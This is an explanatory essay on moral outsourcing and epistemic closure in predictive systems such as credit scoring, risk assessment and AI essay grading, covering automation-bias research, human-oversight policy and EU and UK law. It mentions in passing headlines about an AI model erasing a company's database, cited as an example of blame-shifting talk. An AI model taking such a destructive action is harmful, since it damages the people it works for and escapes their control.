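# Moral outsourcing and epistemic closure in predictive systems: how automated prediction takes over judgement and narrows what can be known

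## What moral outsourcing and epistemic closure mean

A predictive system uses records of past cases to estimate how a new case is likely to turn out. Such systems help banks decide who gets a loan, police forces which streets to patrol, welfare offices whose claims to check, and hospitals whom to treat first. On narrow tasks with a clear outcome, statistical models have often predicted better than experienced people, which is a large part of their appeal. Better prediction does not by itself resolve two worries about these systems, moral outsourcing and epistemic closure. Moral outsourcing means handing a moral decision to a machine, or treating the machine as responsible for a decision that people made. Epistemic closure means that the system's own operation prevents people from getting the evidence that would show it to be wrong.

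### One loan application

An imaginary lender makes small personal loans. It has records of 40,000 loans that its underwriters approved by hand before it had a model. Each record includes the borrower's income, debts, months in the current job, and how the loan turned out. The lender most wants to know whether each borrower could carry the debt, but no database records that, so its analysts chose a proxy, a measurable stand-in. They count a loan as bad if the borrower fell ninety days behind within two years, and as good otherwise. This recorded outcome is the label, which the analysts train the model to predict. The model is a formula, fitted to the 40,000 records, that turns an applicant's details into a number between 0 and 1.

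Joan applies for a $6,000 loan to replace the van she needs for work. She has been in her job for five months, after most of a year caring for her father. The lender's model gives her a score of 0.73. If the scores are well calibrated, about 73 of every 100 people with details like Joan's repay. The lender lends only at 0.80 or above. Its managers chose that threshold, the score at which a prediction triggers an action, by comparing what a default costs with what a repaid loan earns. The lender emails Joan a refusal within a minute.

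The estimate was that Joan would probably repay, but she was refused because her estimated risk of default was above the limit the managers will accept.

Every six months the analysts refit the model on recent loans. The new data include outcomes for applicants who scored above 0.80, but not for Joan, who has no loan to repay. Statisticians use the term selective labels when outcomes exist only for people whom earlier decisions let through. The lender's credit search also stays on Joan's file and becomes an input to the next lender's model. If the lender had offered her a more expensive loan instead of refusing her, the higher payments might have helped cause the default that the lender had priced in, making the forecast a self-fulfilling prediction. In each case, a prediction changes the data used for later predictions, which creates a feedback loop.

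An underwriter could have used the same model as a mere tool, running the numbers when in doubt about a file and then closing the spreadsheet. Sociologists use the word infrastructure for an arrangement that sits inside other arrangements, that people use without assembling it afresh each time, that newcomers learn as part of joining, and that everyone notices mainly when it breaks. The lender's model has become an arrangement of this kind. The call-centre script starts from the score, and investors buy the loans in score bands. New staff learn in their first week what 0.80 means. The application form asks only for what the formula takes in, in a format that credit bureaus fixed long ago for their own purposes. A manager who came to distrust the model would have to replace it one piece at a time, and each new piece would have to fit the old ones. A predictive infrastructure consists of the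 data, models, thresholds and routines through which an institution acts on forecasts about people as a matter of course.

*Beyond Explanation* (2026), which argues for a legal right to test algorithmic decisions, points out that algorithms make identical decisions across thousands of cases. A mistake in the lender's formula therefore affects everyone with details like Joan's, while one underwriter's mistake would have affected only a few people. But uniform treatment also leaves a pattern that outsiders can verify, and a score of 0.73 against a threshold of 0.80 can be tested exactly. Someone with access could change Joan's five months in the job to twenty-four and see whether the score reaches the threshold. Human decisions can rarely be tested so precisely. The test shows how the formula responds to Joan's details, but it cannot show whether she would have repaid.

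### Two senses of moral outsourcing

The phrase "moral outsourcing" comes from Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist trained in political science who became the first global lead for responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture around 2017. Carnegie Council's *Are We Automating the Banality and Radicality of Evil?* (2023) traces it to a TEDx talk she gave in 2018. She defines it as speaking of AI as if it were human in order "to shift the blame of negative consequences from humans to the algorithm". She remarked that nobody complains of "my racist toaster", yet people readily apply such adjectives to AI.

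Chowdhury explained her reasoning more fully in a 2023 interview with Signal, a series of conversations for business audiences. She argued that when people give software a pronoun and say that it "thinks" or "decides", they overlook the choices of engineers and product managers in working out who is responsible and who is liable. She gave the example of engineers building a facial recognition system who said that they did not really know what it did and that it was making the decisions. Chowdhury called this deeply untrue, since people program such systems to optimise for outcomes that people select. She compared it to a car hitting a wall, where the fault lies with whoever built or drove the car.

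Her later examples use the term in the same sense. Speaking to Info-Tech Research Group, she contrasted headlines about an AI model erasing a company's database with the plainer report that a product failed. On the podcast Future Around & Find Out in 2026, she said people are to blame for the layoffs and refusals of medical coverage that executives blame on AI.

Chowdhury holds that companies talk this way on purpose. Her anecdotes and headlines show that the habit is common, but they are weak evidence about motive, and talking this way can deflect blame even when nobody intends it to. A call-centre worker who tells Joan that "the system declined you" may sincerely believe it. Blame can also be deflected without a computer. Carnegie Council likens the deniability that AI offers to the way businesses use consulting firms to justify conduct they would otherwise find hard to defend. The car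 comparison doesn't settle who is responsible, because "built it or drove it" covers many people, including the analysts who chose the label, the managers who chose 0.80, and perhaps a vendor who sold the software. Philosophers' terms for the resulting problems include the responsibility gap, where no person seems fairly answerable for a harm, and agency laundering, where someone obscures their own part by having a process take the action.

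Other writers use the phrase differently. In *The risk of moral outsourcing*, Hassen (2025) uses it to mean delegating ethical decisions themselves to AI. Hassen is concerned with who, if anyone, thinks before a decision, while Chowdhury objects to how people talk after it. Hassen gives three arguments against delegation. The first is that AI systems lack the consciousness and subjective experience that genuine moral agency requires. The second is that formal logic cannot capture the contextual richness of human ethics, and trying to make it do so would mechanise old biases. The third is that people who delegate would let their moral reasoning atrophy while accountability eroded. These arguments are philosophical rather than empirical, and the third includes a prediction about human skill that only observation could confirm.

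Moral outsourcing covers two things. *Decision delegation* is handing a moral decision to a machine, and *responsibility shifting* is treating the machine as answerable for a human decision. A lender could do either without the other. If a loan officer reads Joan's file, decides to refuse her because of a gap in her work history, and then cites the score as the reason, the officer has shifted responsibility without delegating the decision. If the lender instead lets the score threshold settle every application, and its chief executive tells Joan that she herself is answerable for the policy, the lender has delegated the decision but kept responsibility for it.

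The two senses are in some tension, but people can delegate a decision to AI even if Chowdhury is right that it "isn't doing anything". Delegation in the sense that matters is an arrangement among people. It exists when an institution attaches consequences to a score and nobody considers the case in between. One can establish this about the lender by checking who reads the files, without any theory of how its model works. Hassen's argument from consciousness bears on whether such an arrangement is wise, not whether it exists.

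### Three senses of epistemic closure

In the theory of knowledge, epistemic closure is a principle about inference. In mathematics, a set is closed under a relation when its members stand in that relation only to other members. *Epistemic Closure*, Alspector-Kelly's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that when this idea is applied to knowledge, anyone who knows P, and believes Q because P implies it, must also know Q. For example, someone who counts twelve colleagues at a meeting where ten make a quorum knows that there is a quorum. Most philosophers accept the principle as the default position, but Robert Nozick and Fred Dretske denied that it always holds. In Dretske's example, a visitor to a zoo sees a zebra and knows that it is one. If the animal is a zebra, it is not a mule in disguise, but the visitor has done nothing to rule out a disguised mule, which would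 look the same.

The political sense of "epistemic closure" dates from 2010, when Julian Sanchez, then at the libertarian Cato Institute, applied the phrase to American conservative media. Cohen (2010), in *‘Epistemic Closure’?*, reported on the resulting quarrel in the New York Times. In a passage quoted in The New Republic's *The Right And Epistemic Closure*, Sanchez described a network of outlets so complete that whatever conflicted with its picture "can be dismissed out of hand" as the product of a hostile press. In a follow-up, Sanchez (2010), in *A Coda on Closure*, said that he had probably borrowed the words unconsciously from his undergraduate philosophy, where they have an unrelated meaning, and that linking the two would only confuse people. He did not try to prove that conservatives were worse than their opponents in this respect, and thought that a list of examples would persuade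 nobody.

Two of Sanchez's clarifications are useful beyond American politics. First, he meant epistemic closure as a property of a group. It arises when people with ordinary confirmation bias have enough outlets to form a whole media world and a standing reason to distrust everything outside it. The individuals need not be closed-minded, and he noticed that they were often far too willing to entertain outlandish new ideas, provided that these came from trusted sources. Second, closure did not require isolation, because people inside the bubble saw contrary reports but gave them no weight. Sanchez cited research suggesting that frequent visitors to partisan sites were also more likely to visit the other side's sites.

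For predictive systems, epistemic closure is the condition in which a system's own operation prevents the evidence that would show it wrong from appearing or from counting. It can come about in two ways:

- Disconfirming evidence is *not produced*. Joan never receives a loan, so she never repays one, and no record arises that could contradict her refusal.
- Disconfirming evidence is produced and *does not count*. Suppose that a branch manager ignores the threshold and lends to forty people who scored around 0.73, and that thirty-nine repay. If the analysts drop these loans from the next round of training because they breached policy, the outcomes exist and change nothing.

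The dispute over the philosophers' principle produced a test that applies here, though the principle itself plays no part. Nozick proposed that knowledge must be sensitive, meaning that a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. The lender believes that people like Joan repay about 73 times in 100, based on loans from before the threshold existed. If such people now repaid 95 times in 100, the lender would still believe the same thing, because it lends to none of them.

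Nozick also considered a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her he was fine, so she would have believed he was well either way. Nozick answered that she still knows he is well, because she looked at him, and looking would have revealed an illness. The lender can similarly check its predictions about the borrowers it approves, because it sees whether they repay. It cannot observe this for the applicants it rejects, so it would keep believing its predictions about them even if those predictions were wrong.

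Closure therefore applies to particular errors, and a system can quickly correct its mistakes in one direction while staying closed to those in the other. If the lender's model is too generous, defaults will pile up and somebody will notice. If it is too strict, the lender misses profits that never show in its accounts and Joan goes without a van, but neither loss reaches the training data.

This use of the term is not standard. Recent writing on AI applies the same phrase, or similar ones, to other things. *Epistemic Closure and Falsifiability in AI-Mediated Self-Referential Systems* (2026) is about theories that people develop in conversation with an AI agent that also serves as the outside check on them. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) coins "eikotic closure", from the Greek for what is likely, for the moment when a plausible answer is treated as an established result and the remaining uncertainty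 is overlooked. Both papers concern language models and the people who read their output. Neither requires an institution to act on a forecast and thereby determine which facts will ever exist, as the lender does.

### Judgement and calculation

What people hand over in moral outsourcing is usually called judgement, and it is usually contrasted with calculation. Hannah Arendt drew that contrast in a 1971 essay on the Pentagon Papers, the leaked official history of American policy in Vietnam. She was struck that officials' memoranda ascribed percentages to the risks and returns of what they were contemplating, as though they had found laws for human affairs. They "did not judge; they calculated", she wrote. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who built the early chatbot ELIZA, took up the point in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), whose subtitle is *From Judgment to Calculation*.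 *The Limits of Computation* describes the book as concerned with why human thought cannot be reduced to logical functions. Weizenbaum argued, for example, that a recipe would be an algorithm only if cooks had a perfectly unambiguous language and were identical in every respect that bears on cooking. In practice, people follow recipes well because they fill in what the words leave out.

Arendt had already described how a person can act without judgement. Reporting on the 1961 trial of Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Nazi deportations, she was struck by how ordinary he seemed, a man who had done evil by following instructions without questioning them. Carnegie Council extends the thought to AI, while denying that its developers do anything analogous to Eichmann's crimes. The comparison is limited to the fact that a person can follow every step of a procedure correctly without ever asking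 what it does to the people it affects. A lender with a detailed enough rule book could do this without a computer, as Eichmann did. On Arendt's account, judging requires looking at the matter from the standpoint of other people, which following a procedure does not require.

*Reckoning and Judgment*, Brian Cantwell Smith's summary of the argument in his 2019 book, gives a more recent version of the distinction. Reckoning is the calculative rationality at which computers excel. Judgement is "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" that is appropriate to its situation and, Smith adds elsewhere, accountable to it. On this view, a system that judges must understand that its representations are about a world, that the world may differ from them, and that the difference matters. Smith also held that nothing in AI as conceived in 2019 came close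 to this, but the distinction can stand without that claim. The lender's model is clearly reckoning, because it combines "five months" with other entries and returns 0.73, and the arithmetic would be the same if Joan did not exist.

Smith's standard for judgement is high, and many people don't meet it. A tired underwriter working down a checklist is reckoning, and may do it worse than the model. Some philosophers would also reject the contrast between reckoning and judgement. Hobbes defined reason as nothing but reckoning, and a utilitarian may see a hard moral choice as a maximisation problem that requires good data more than engagement with the world. It is also hard to tell which tasks call for judgement, because tasks tend to look like mere calculation once a machine does them well. A more modest definition, which avoids some of these problems, is that judgement means deciding what matters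 in a particular case and answering for the decision. In Joan's case, that would include asking whether a year spent caring for a parent is the kind of gap the employment field was meant to detect.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) connects judgement with the problem of closure. It argues that people check claims against evidence, run into counterexamples and revise their judgements, while generative systems have no such loop inside them. In the lender's case, the institution could supply the loop, because an underwriter who once turned down someone like Joan might hear a year later that she had done well elsewhere, and think again. When the refusal is automated, there is no underwriter to learn from her case.

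Stader (2024) argues in *Algorithms Don’t Have A Future* that calculation cannot replace judgement if the two differ as deeply as the critics maintain. Calculation always depends on human judgement to connect it with real objects and purposes, and computation changes the range and transparency of that judgement. A cook, for example, adds a dash of salt to a cake without knowing the quantity, but the programmer of a cake-baking machine must specify exactly how much to add, when and where. Each of these choices is a judgement that becomes a settled fact in the design. People who use the output rely on those judgements without re-examining them, much as everyone relies on prejudgements in daily life. Stader does not condemn this, but asks that the judgements built into a system be open to view, so that its users can tell what they are relying on.

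The objection is right that human judgement went into the lender's refusal of Joan. People decided that ninety days late counts as bad, that months in a job are worth recording but reasons for leaving one are not, and that the cutoff is 0.80. But all of these judgements were about applicants in general, and most came before she applied. If judgement includes deciding what matters in the particular case, nobody judged Joan's application.

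## How a score becomes the decision

In the lender's first months with the model, underwriters read every file and treated the score as one more piece of information about the applicant. The office routine then changed several times, each time for an ordinary business reason, until a formula was sending refusals like the email Joan received within a minute.

### Five steps in the lender's office

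The analysts took the first step when they chose the label. Underwriters used to ask whether an applicant could carry the debt, but the label records only whether a borrower fell ninety days behind within two years. A borrower who skipped meals to pay on time therefore counts as good, and one who fell that far behind during a long hospital stay but later repaid everything counts as bad. Underwriters could once argue over a particular file about what "carrying the debt" meant, but the routine had no place for that argument after the analysts fixed the label.

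A language model can take over even this step. Suppose the lender has one read the notes that applicants attach and tag each work history as "stable" or "unstable". Reasonable people would differ on which tag fits Joan, who spent a year caring for her father. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) call it ambiguity collapse when a model settles on one reading of a term that people could reasonably read in several ways. One of their examples is a hiring manager who has a model rank candidates by how "qualified" they are. Anyone who objects to the ninety-day label can find the analysts who chose it, but nobody at the lender decided what "stable" means.

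The managers then set the threshold. If *p* is the chance that an applicant repays, *G* is what the lender earns on a repaid loan and *L* is what it loses on a default, lending is profitable on average when *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*). If a loan of Joan's size earns $900 when repaid and loses $3,600 on default, the break-even point is 3,600 / 4,500, or 0.80. At Joan's 0.73, the lender expects to gain $657 and lose $972, an average loss of $315 per loan. The arithmetic is correct, but it counts only the lender's money. If the managers had also counted each repaid loan as worth $450 to the borrower, the threshold would have dropped to about 0.727, and Joan would have got the loan for her van. How much weight to give the borrower's interest is a moral decision, which the managers made, perhaps without noticing, when they left that interest out of the calculation.

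Next, the score began to set the default decision. At first the underwriters saw it in a corner of the screen and typed in their own decision. Then the software team, to save keystrokes, made the form open with "decline" already selected for anyone under 0.80. Judges in Virginia saw a risk assessment presented in much the same way when they sentenced people for nonviolent felonies. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) describes a ticked box on the cover sheet of the sentencing guidelines, "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". To see the risk score behind it, a judge had to page through the worksheets.

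The fourth step was to require reasons only from underwriters who disagreed with the preselected decision. An underwriter who agrees with a preselected refusal clicks once, while one who disagrees must write a paragraph and wait for a manager to approve it. The lender's compliance department had a good reason for wanting this rule, since unexplained exceptions can conceal favouritism. But the rule also makes agreeing easier than disagreeing, and it leaves no record of why anybody agreed.

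Virginia's rules about reasons had a different fault. Judges had to justify a sentence in writing only if it fell outside the guidelines range, and the state had introduced the risk assessment by widening that range. A judge could therefore divert a low-risk defendant from prison, or ignore the recommendation and impose a guideline prison term, without explaining either choice. Lumbroso draws on an econometric study by Stevenson and Doleac (2024), who found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12–24% longer than those of white defendants with the same risk score. The gap barely changed when they used a version of the score that included race, so it does not seem to reflect risks that the official score missed. The study does not establish that the tool made the disparity worse, and Lumbroso grants that a duty to give reasons might not have reduced it. But because judges did not have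 to give reasons for choices within the widened range, an auditor might be unable to find the grounds for a particular sentence, and the disparity came to light only when economists looked at the sentences in aggregate.

Finally, underwriters are short of time. An underwriter with 120 files in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each. If a proper reading takes fifteen minutes, the underwriter can read only 32 files and must let the other 88 through unread.

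After six months the managers looked at the logs and found that underwriters had changed about 3 in every 100 suggested refusals. They concluded that the review added nothing and let the software send refusals by itself. This inference was weak, because one would expect few changes if the score were nearly always right, but also if underwriters had four minutes, a preselected answer and a form to fill in whenever they disagreed. Most of the decision had already shifted to the software before the managers ended the review.

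### What people do with a score in front of them

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulation. Students without an automated aid noticed 97% of the critical events. Students with a mostly reliable aid noticed only 59% of the same events when the aid failed to announce them. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it in about 65% of cases.

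Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by automated advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to 45%. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a twenty-hour course on using AI. Half of them saw language model advice with errors planted in three of six cases, and their diagnostic accuracy was 73%, against 85% for those who saw sound advice. The trial was small, but its participants knew more about the weaknesses of these systems than most people whom institutions assign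 to check them.

Other research has found people less deferential. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked Dutch participants to decide about teachers' contracts. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence. In a first study of 605 people and a second of 904, participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. The second study found selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

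A third study, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find selective adherence. The researchers suggest that officials had become wary after the recent revelation that Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. That explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. Selective adherence therefore appeared in one sample of citizens but not among the officials whose behaviour matters most.

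A more recent experiment on hiring suggests that people simply defer to the system's advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen job candidates with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system strongly favoured one group, participants chose that group up to 90% of the time, even when the preference ran against common stereotypes. If they had been using the advice only as cover for their own prejudices, they should have resisted it in those cases. Taking an implicit association test beforehand made participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, which suggests that a fairly light intervention can change how people treat advice.

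Records from working institutions are harder to interpret than experiments. Spain's interior ministry has used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software returns a risk level, which determines how much protection she gets. Officers may raise the level but not lower it. An external audit by the Eticas Foundation (2022) reported that they left it unchanged in about 95% of cases. The New York Times reported in 2024 that partners or former partners had killed 247 women after VioGén assessed them. It also reported that, in a judicial review of 98 such killings, the system had rated 55 of the victims at negligible or low risk. These figures predate VioGén 2, a revision the ministry introduced in 2025.

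Writers on automation bias often cite the 95% agreement rate, but it does not show whether the officers were checking, because officers who examined every case carefully might also agree with a good instrument that often. A better measure would be how often they raised the level when it was too low, which corresponds to the 20% and 45% in the mammography experiment. The killings show that some levels were too low, but they are a small sample of all the cases, and a low estimated risk still leaves some chance of harm.

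People also override too much. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasting mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. Employees hired with the test stayed about 15% longer, and managers who more often overruled its ranking hired people who left sooner. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimated that 90% of the bail judges in its sample did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better and their overrides were also fairer.

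People can trust a model's recommendations too much in some cases and too little in others, because both errors are failures to tell a good recommendation from a bad one. If a lender told its underwriters to override the model more often, they would correct some wrong refusals and add some bad loans, and nobody could predict the proportion from the override rate. The result depends on whether the underwriter has information that the model lacks and knows when it is relevant. The reason for Joan's career gap is information of that kind, but an underwriter's dislike of van drivers is not.

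In all of these studies, someone else had decided that people would work with a score. Experiments such as those in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* study people who choose for themselves whether to give a machine a task that rewards cheating.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

Legislators have mostly responded to these dangers by requiring that a person stay involved. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that they do harm. The policies rely on people to notice an algorithm's errors, discount its biases and depart from it when a case calls for that, but experiments and field studies suggest that people cannot do this reliably. Green also argues that the promise of human oversight lets agencies adopt tools that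 the public would otherwise reject as too faulty or unfair. He adds that when such a tool causes harm, attention turns to the front-line worker who failed to stop it and away from the officials who bought it.

Green wants to shift the burden of proof to agencies rather than have them automate fully. Before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that the algorithm belongs in the decision at all and that the agency's planned form of oversight has worked in tests, then submit that case to public review. At the lender, an outside body would ask for evidence that underwriters with four minutes a file can pick out wrongful refusals, and the lender would have no such evidence.

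The best reply accepts most of the evidence but disputes how widely it applies. Most studies of oversight test people in a single arrangement, and people perform differently in others. Lumbroso collects several examples. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people rely less on wrong recommendations if they must commit to their own decision before seeing the machine's. Chen and colleagues (2023) found that examples people could reason from helped them decide, but showing them which features had influenced the output did not. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations from language models made people trust right and wrong answers alike, and that people told the two apart better when they had a source to check or could spot an inconsistency. The bail judges who outperformed their algorithm are further evidence that some people can oversee an algorithm effectively.

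On this view, a human's presence alone does not count as oversight. For medicine, *Accountability for large language models in health care* requires that clinicians have the time, authority and workflow support to question, reject or override an output, and that the institution assign responsibility for foreseeable failures before it deploys the model. Lumbroso would also require every consequential choice to be recorded with the condition that would have reversed it, in a form that an outsider can test. The lender's underwriter would have to write something like "decline, because of five months in the job; approve if the gap before it had a cause that is now over". An auditor with Joan's file could then see that the underwriter had not asked about the cause. If the underwriter could name no condition, that would suggest a rubber stamp, which Lumbroso defines as approval that would have come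 regardless of the content.

Lumbroso concedes that such records may be rationalisations when people write them after the decision, for an audience whose wishes they know. For AI agents, he proposes changing the stated condition and rerunning the case to see whether the decision changes. This test wouldn't work on an underwriter who remembers the file. An auditor could give altered files to other underwriters, but that would test the office rather than the person who refused Joan.

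The reply refutes the claim that people cannot oversee predictive systems, but it is a much weaker defence of oversight rules as legislators have usually written them, since those rules rarely require anyone to show that the oversight works. If underwriters spent fifteen minutes on each file and entered their own decision first, the lender would also lose most of the savings for which it bought the model. Participants in Buçinca's experiment liked the more effective designs less, too. An institution that chooses its own form of oversight therefore has reasons to choose a weak one, which is the strongest argument for Green's demand that it prove its case to somebody else first.

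### Mühlhoff's two measures, and the grading of essays

The lender fixed in advance what its model's score would trigger, but a general-purpose language model comes with no such rule. Users can ask it for a sum, a summary or a verdict in the same text box. Rainer Mühlhoff, a philosopher at Osnabrück University, proposes a way to distinguish these uses in his article *From delegation to moral abdication*. Mühlhoff (2026) explains in *New open-access article* that he classifies them by concrete ways of prompting and working, because sorting by sector or type of task misses what matters. The classification measures how much judgement the user delegates to the model and how much control the user keeps over the knowledge the model draws on.

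Four requests from a loan officer show that how much judgement the officer delegates and how much of the knowledge the officer controls can vary independently. An officer who pastes in Joan's bank statements and asks for her total monthly repayments delegates almost no judgement and supplies all the facts. An officer who asks what delivery drivers usually earn keeps the judgement but relies on what the model learned in training. An officer who supplies the complete lending policy and Joan's file, and asks whether to approve her, controls much of the knowledge but delegates the judgement. An officer who types "Is this a good borrower?" under a scanned application gives up both the judgement and control of the knowledge.

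Mühlhoff treats prompts as "delegation artifacts", documents that show how a user has divided the work between person and machine. He argues chiefly that language models should remain tools, and that users must control the knowledge base, judge independently, and be able to justify the decision and take responsibility for it. If these conditions aren't met, in his view, delegation risks becoming moral abdication.

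The demand for control may look too strong, since nobody who consults an encyclopaedia controls what is in it either. But a reader can cite the entry, compare it with another and find the same words there tomorrow. If control means being able to inspect and repeat in this way, the demand is reasonable, and automated grading shows what happens without it. (Mühlhoff's other case is the termination of contracts in public administration.)

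Several German companies sell schools software that passes pupils' essays to a large language model and returns comments and marks. Mühlhoff and Quägwer (2026), in *Automatisierte Korrektur mit KI?*, tested two of these products, FelloFish and Edaira. They reused ten simulated pupils' essays from an earlier study, where the assigned question was whether to lower the voting age to fourteen. The essays ranged from very good to a three-sentence near-refusal to do the task. One was about a day at the swimming pool, and another was written by ChatGPT. Mühlhoff and Quägwer submitted each essay, unchanged, to each tool ten times.

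When the same essay was marked repeatedly, its results differed by up to 24 percentage points on FelloFish and up to 35 on Edaira. The average spread for essays written by people was 12 points on FelloFish and 19 on Edaira. FelloFish scored the swimming-pool essay at 0% every time, while Edaira's marks for it ranged from 6% to 19%. On single criteria, FelloFish's marks differed by up to 40 points. A teacher would not normally see this variation, because few would think to have the same essay marked twice. This is epistemic closure in its simplest form, since the second mark that would reveal the error is not normally produced.

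The two tools differ less on Mühlhoff's measures than their designs suggest. A teacher using FelloFish can write the criteria. Edaira generates criteria from the assignment, and a teacher who accepts them has delegated the choice of what counts as a good essay as well as the marking. This resembles the lender's choice of label, except that no analyst is accountable for it. Both providers write hidden instructions to the language model and can change the instructions or the model without telling anyone. A teacher asked to justify a mark could point to the criteria and the tool's comments, but could not explain why the essay got 61% rather than 80%, or promise that it would get 61% again.

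FelloFish also seemed to give higher marks to its own wording. When the researchers copied its suggested sentences into an essay, the revised essay scored on average 7.6 points higher than one that made the same improvements in other words, and 13.6 points higher than one they had revised independently. This finding is suggestive at best because, as Mühlhoff (2026) concedes in *Rebuttal zu unseren Studien über KI-Korrektur- und Feedbacktools für den Schulunterricht*, no independent, blinded assessors had confirmed that the versions were equally good, and each version received only one mark from a tool whose marks vary. He also withdraws the general claim that the tools give AI-written texts higher marks, since the test included only one such text, though it did receive the highest average mark from both tools.

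Critics of the studies objected that teachers' marks vary too. Mühlhoff answers that he never compared the tools with teachers, and that human error does not show that a machine is good enough. This is a sound defence of the tests, which set out to show that particular failures occur and did so. But a school choosing between teachers and machines still needs the comparison, and machines might do better in it than these products suggest. Mühlhoff himself cites Huang, Palermo and Wilson (2026), who found that a version of GPT-4o trained for the task came close to human agreement on 1,768 English essays by third- and fourth-grade children.

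Even if a machine agreed with human markers, we would not know what it was responding to. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) had six language models rate news outlets. The ratings often matched those of experts, but the models may have relied on associations between words where the experts applied criteria. Marking in this way would disadvantage a pupil who writes well in an unusual style.

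*Chatbots im Schulunterricht* (Muehlhoff and Henningsen, 2024), the earlier study that supplied the essays, examined a grading tool from the company fobizz. According to Mühlhoff's rebuttal, the tool missed a simple false statement in all five runs. The rebuttal also reports a reliability coefficient of 0.72, which means the tool kept the ten essays in roughly the same order even as individual marks changed. That helps a school that wants a ranking, but does little for a pupil whose mark fell. On 2 August 2026 fobizz announced that it would no longer offer the tool as standard. The company said that a year and a half of development had not eliminated the variation, which it called a structural limitation of the technology in its present form.

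When the Senate, the government of the city-state of Bremen, had to respond to the fobizz study, legislators also asked how pupils could tell that an AI tool had graded them and how they could complain (Bremen Senate, 2025). A teacher signs the report card in any case. Lawyers in other fields, above all credit, have had to decide whether this kind of sign-off makes the result a human decision.

### When the law treats a score as the decision

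Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An institution may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented. When the institution relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the outcome. If Joan lived in the EU, the article would cover her one-minute refusal, as the GDPR's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

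A lender might try to avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by paying someone to click "confirm". European data protection authorities anticipated this and advised that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The case is harder when one company calculates the score and a bank acts on it, because the bank can say that its own staff decided and the scoring company can say that it only supplied a number.

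The EU Court of Justice ruled on that arrangement in December 2023. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as trade secrets. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. In this case, a poor score almost always led the bank to refuse a loan. The judges reasoned that any other reading would leave a gap in protection, because only the bank would owe the applicant an explanation, and it would not have the agency's information about how the score was produced.

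Under the judgment, whether a score counts as the decision depends on its effect in practice, even if a person at the bank signs off. If the same test applied to other institutions, an office that changed 3 in 100 suggested refusals would struggle to argue that its staff made the decisions. But the court did not say how much reliance counts as strong reliance. A test based only on the percentage of suggestions changed would also treat an office that carefully checks a very good score the same as one that never checks.

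In February 2025 the same court ruled on what explanation people can demand. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula was not enough. The judges added that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. For Joan, that could mean learning that her application would have passed if she had been in her job for twenty-four months. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

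In February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with more permissive rules. Companies may now make most significant decisions automatically, provided that they inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone assessing that must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Review by an underwriter with four minutes and a preselected answer may or may not count as meaningful, depending on what regulators and courts come to accept. People also disagree about whether there is a moral right to a human decision, whatever the law says.

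The EU's AI Act regulates the design of the system before any decision takes place. It classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, decide not to use the system, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions explicitly. Article 26 requires the institution using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

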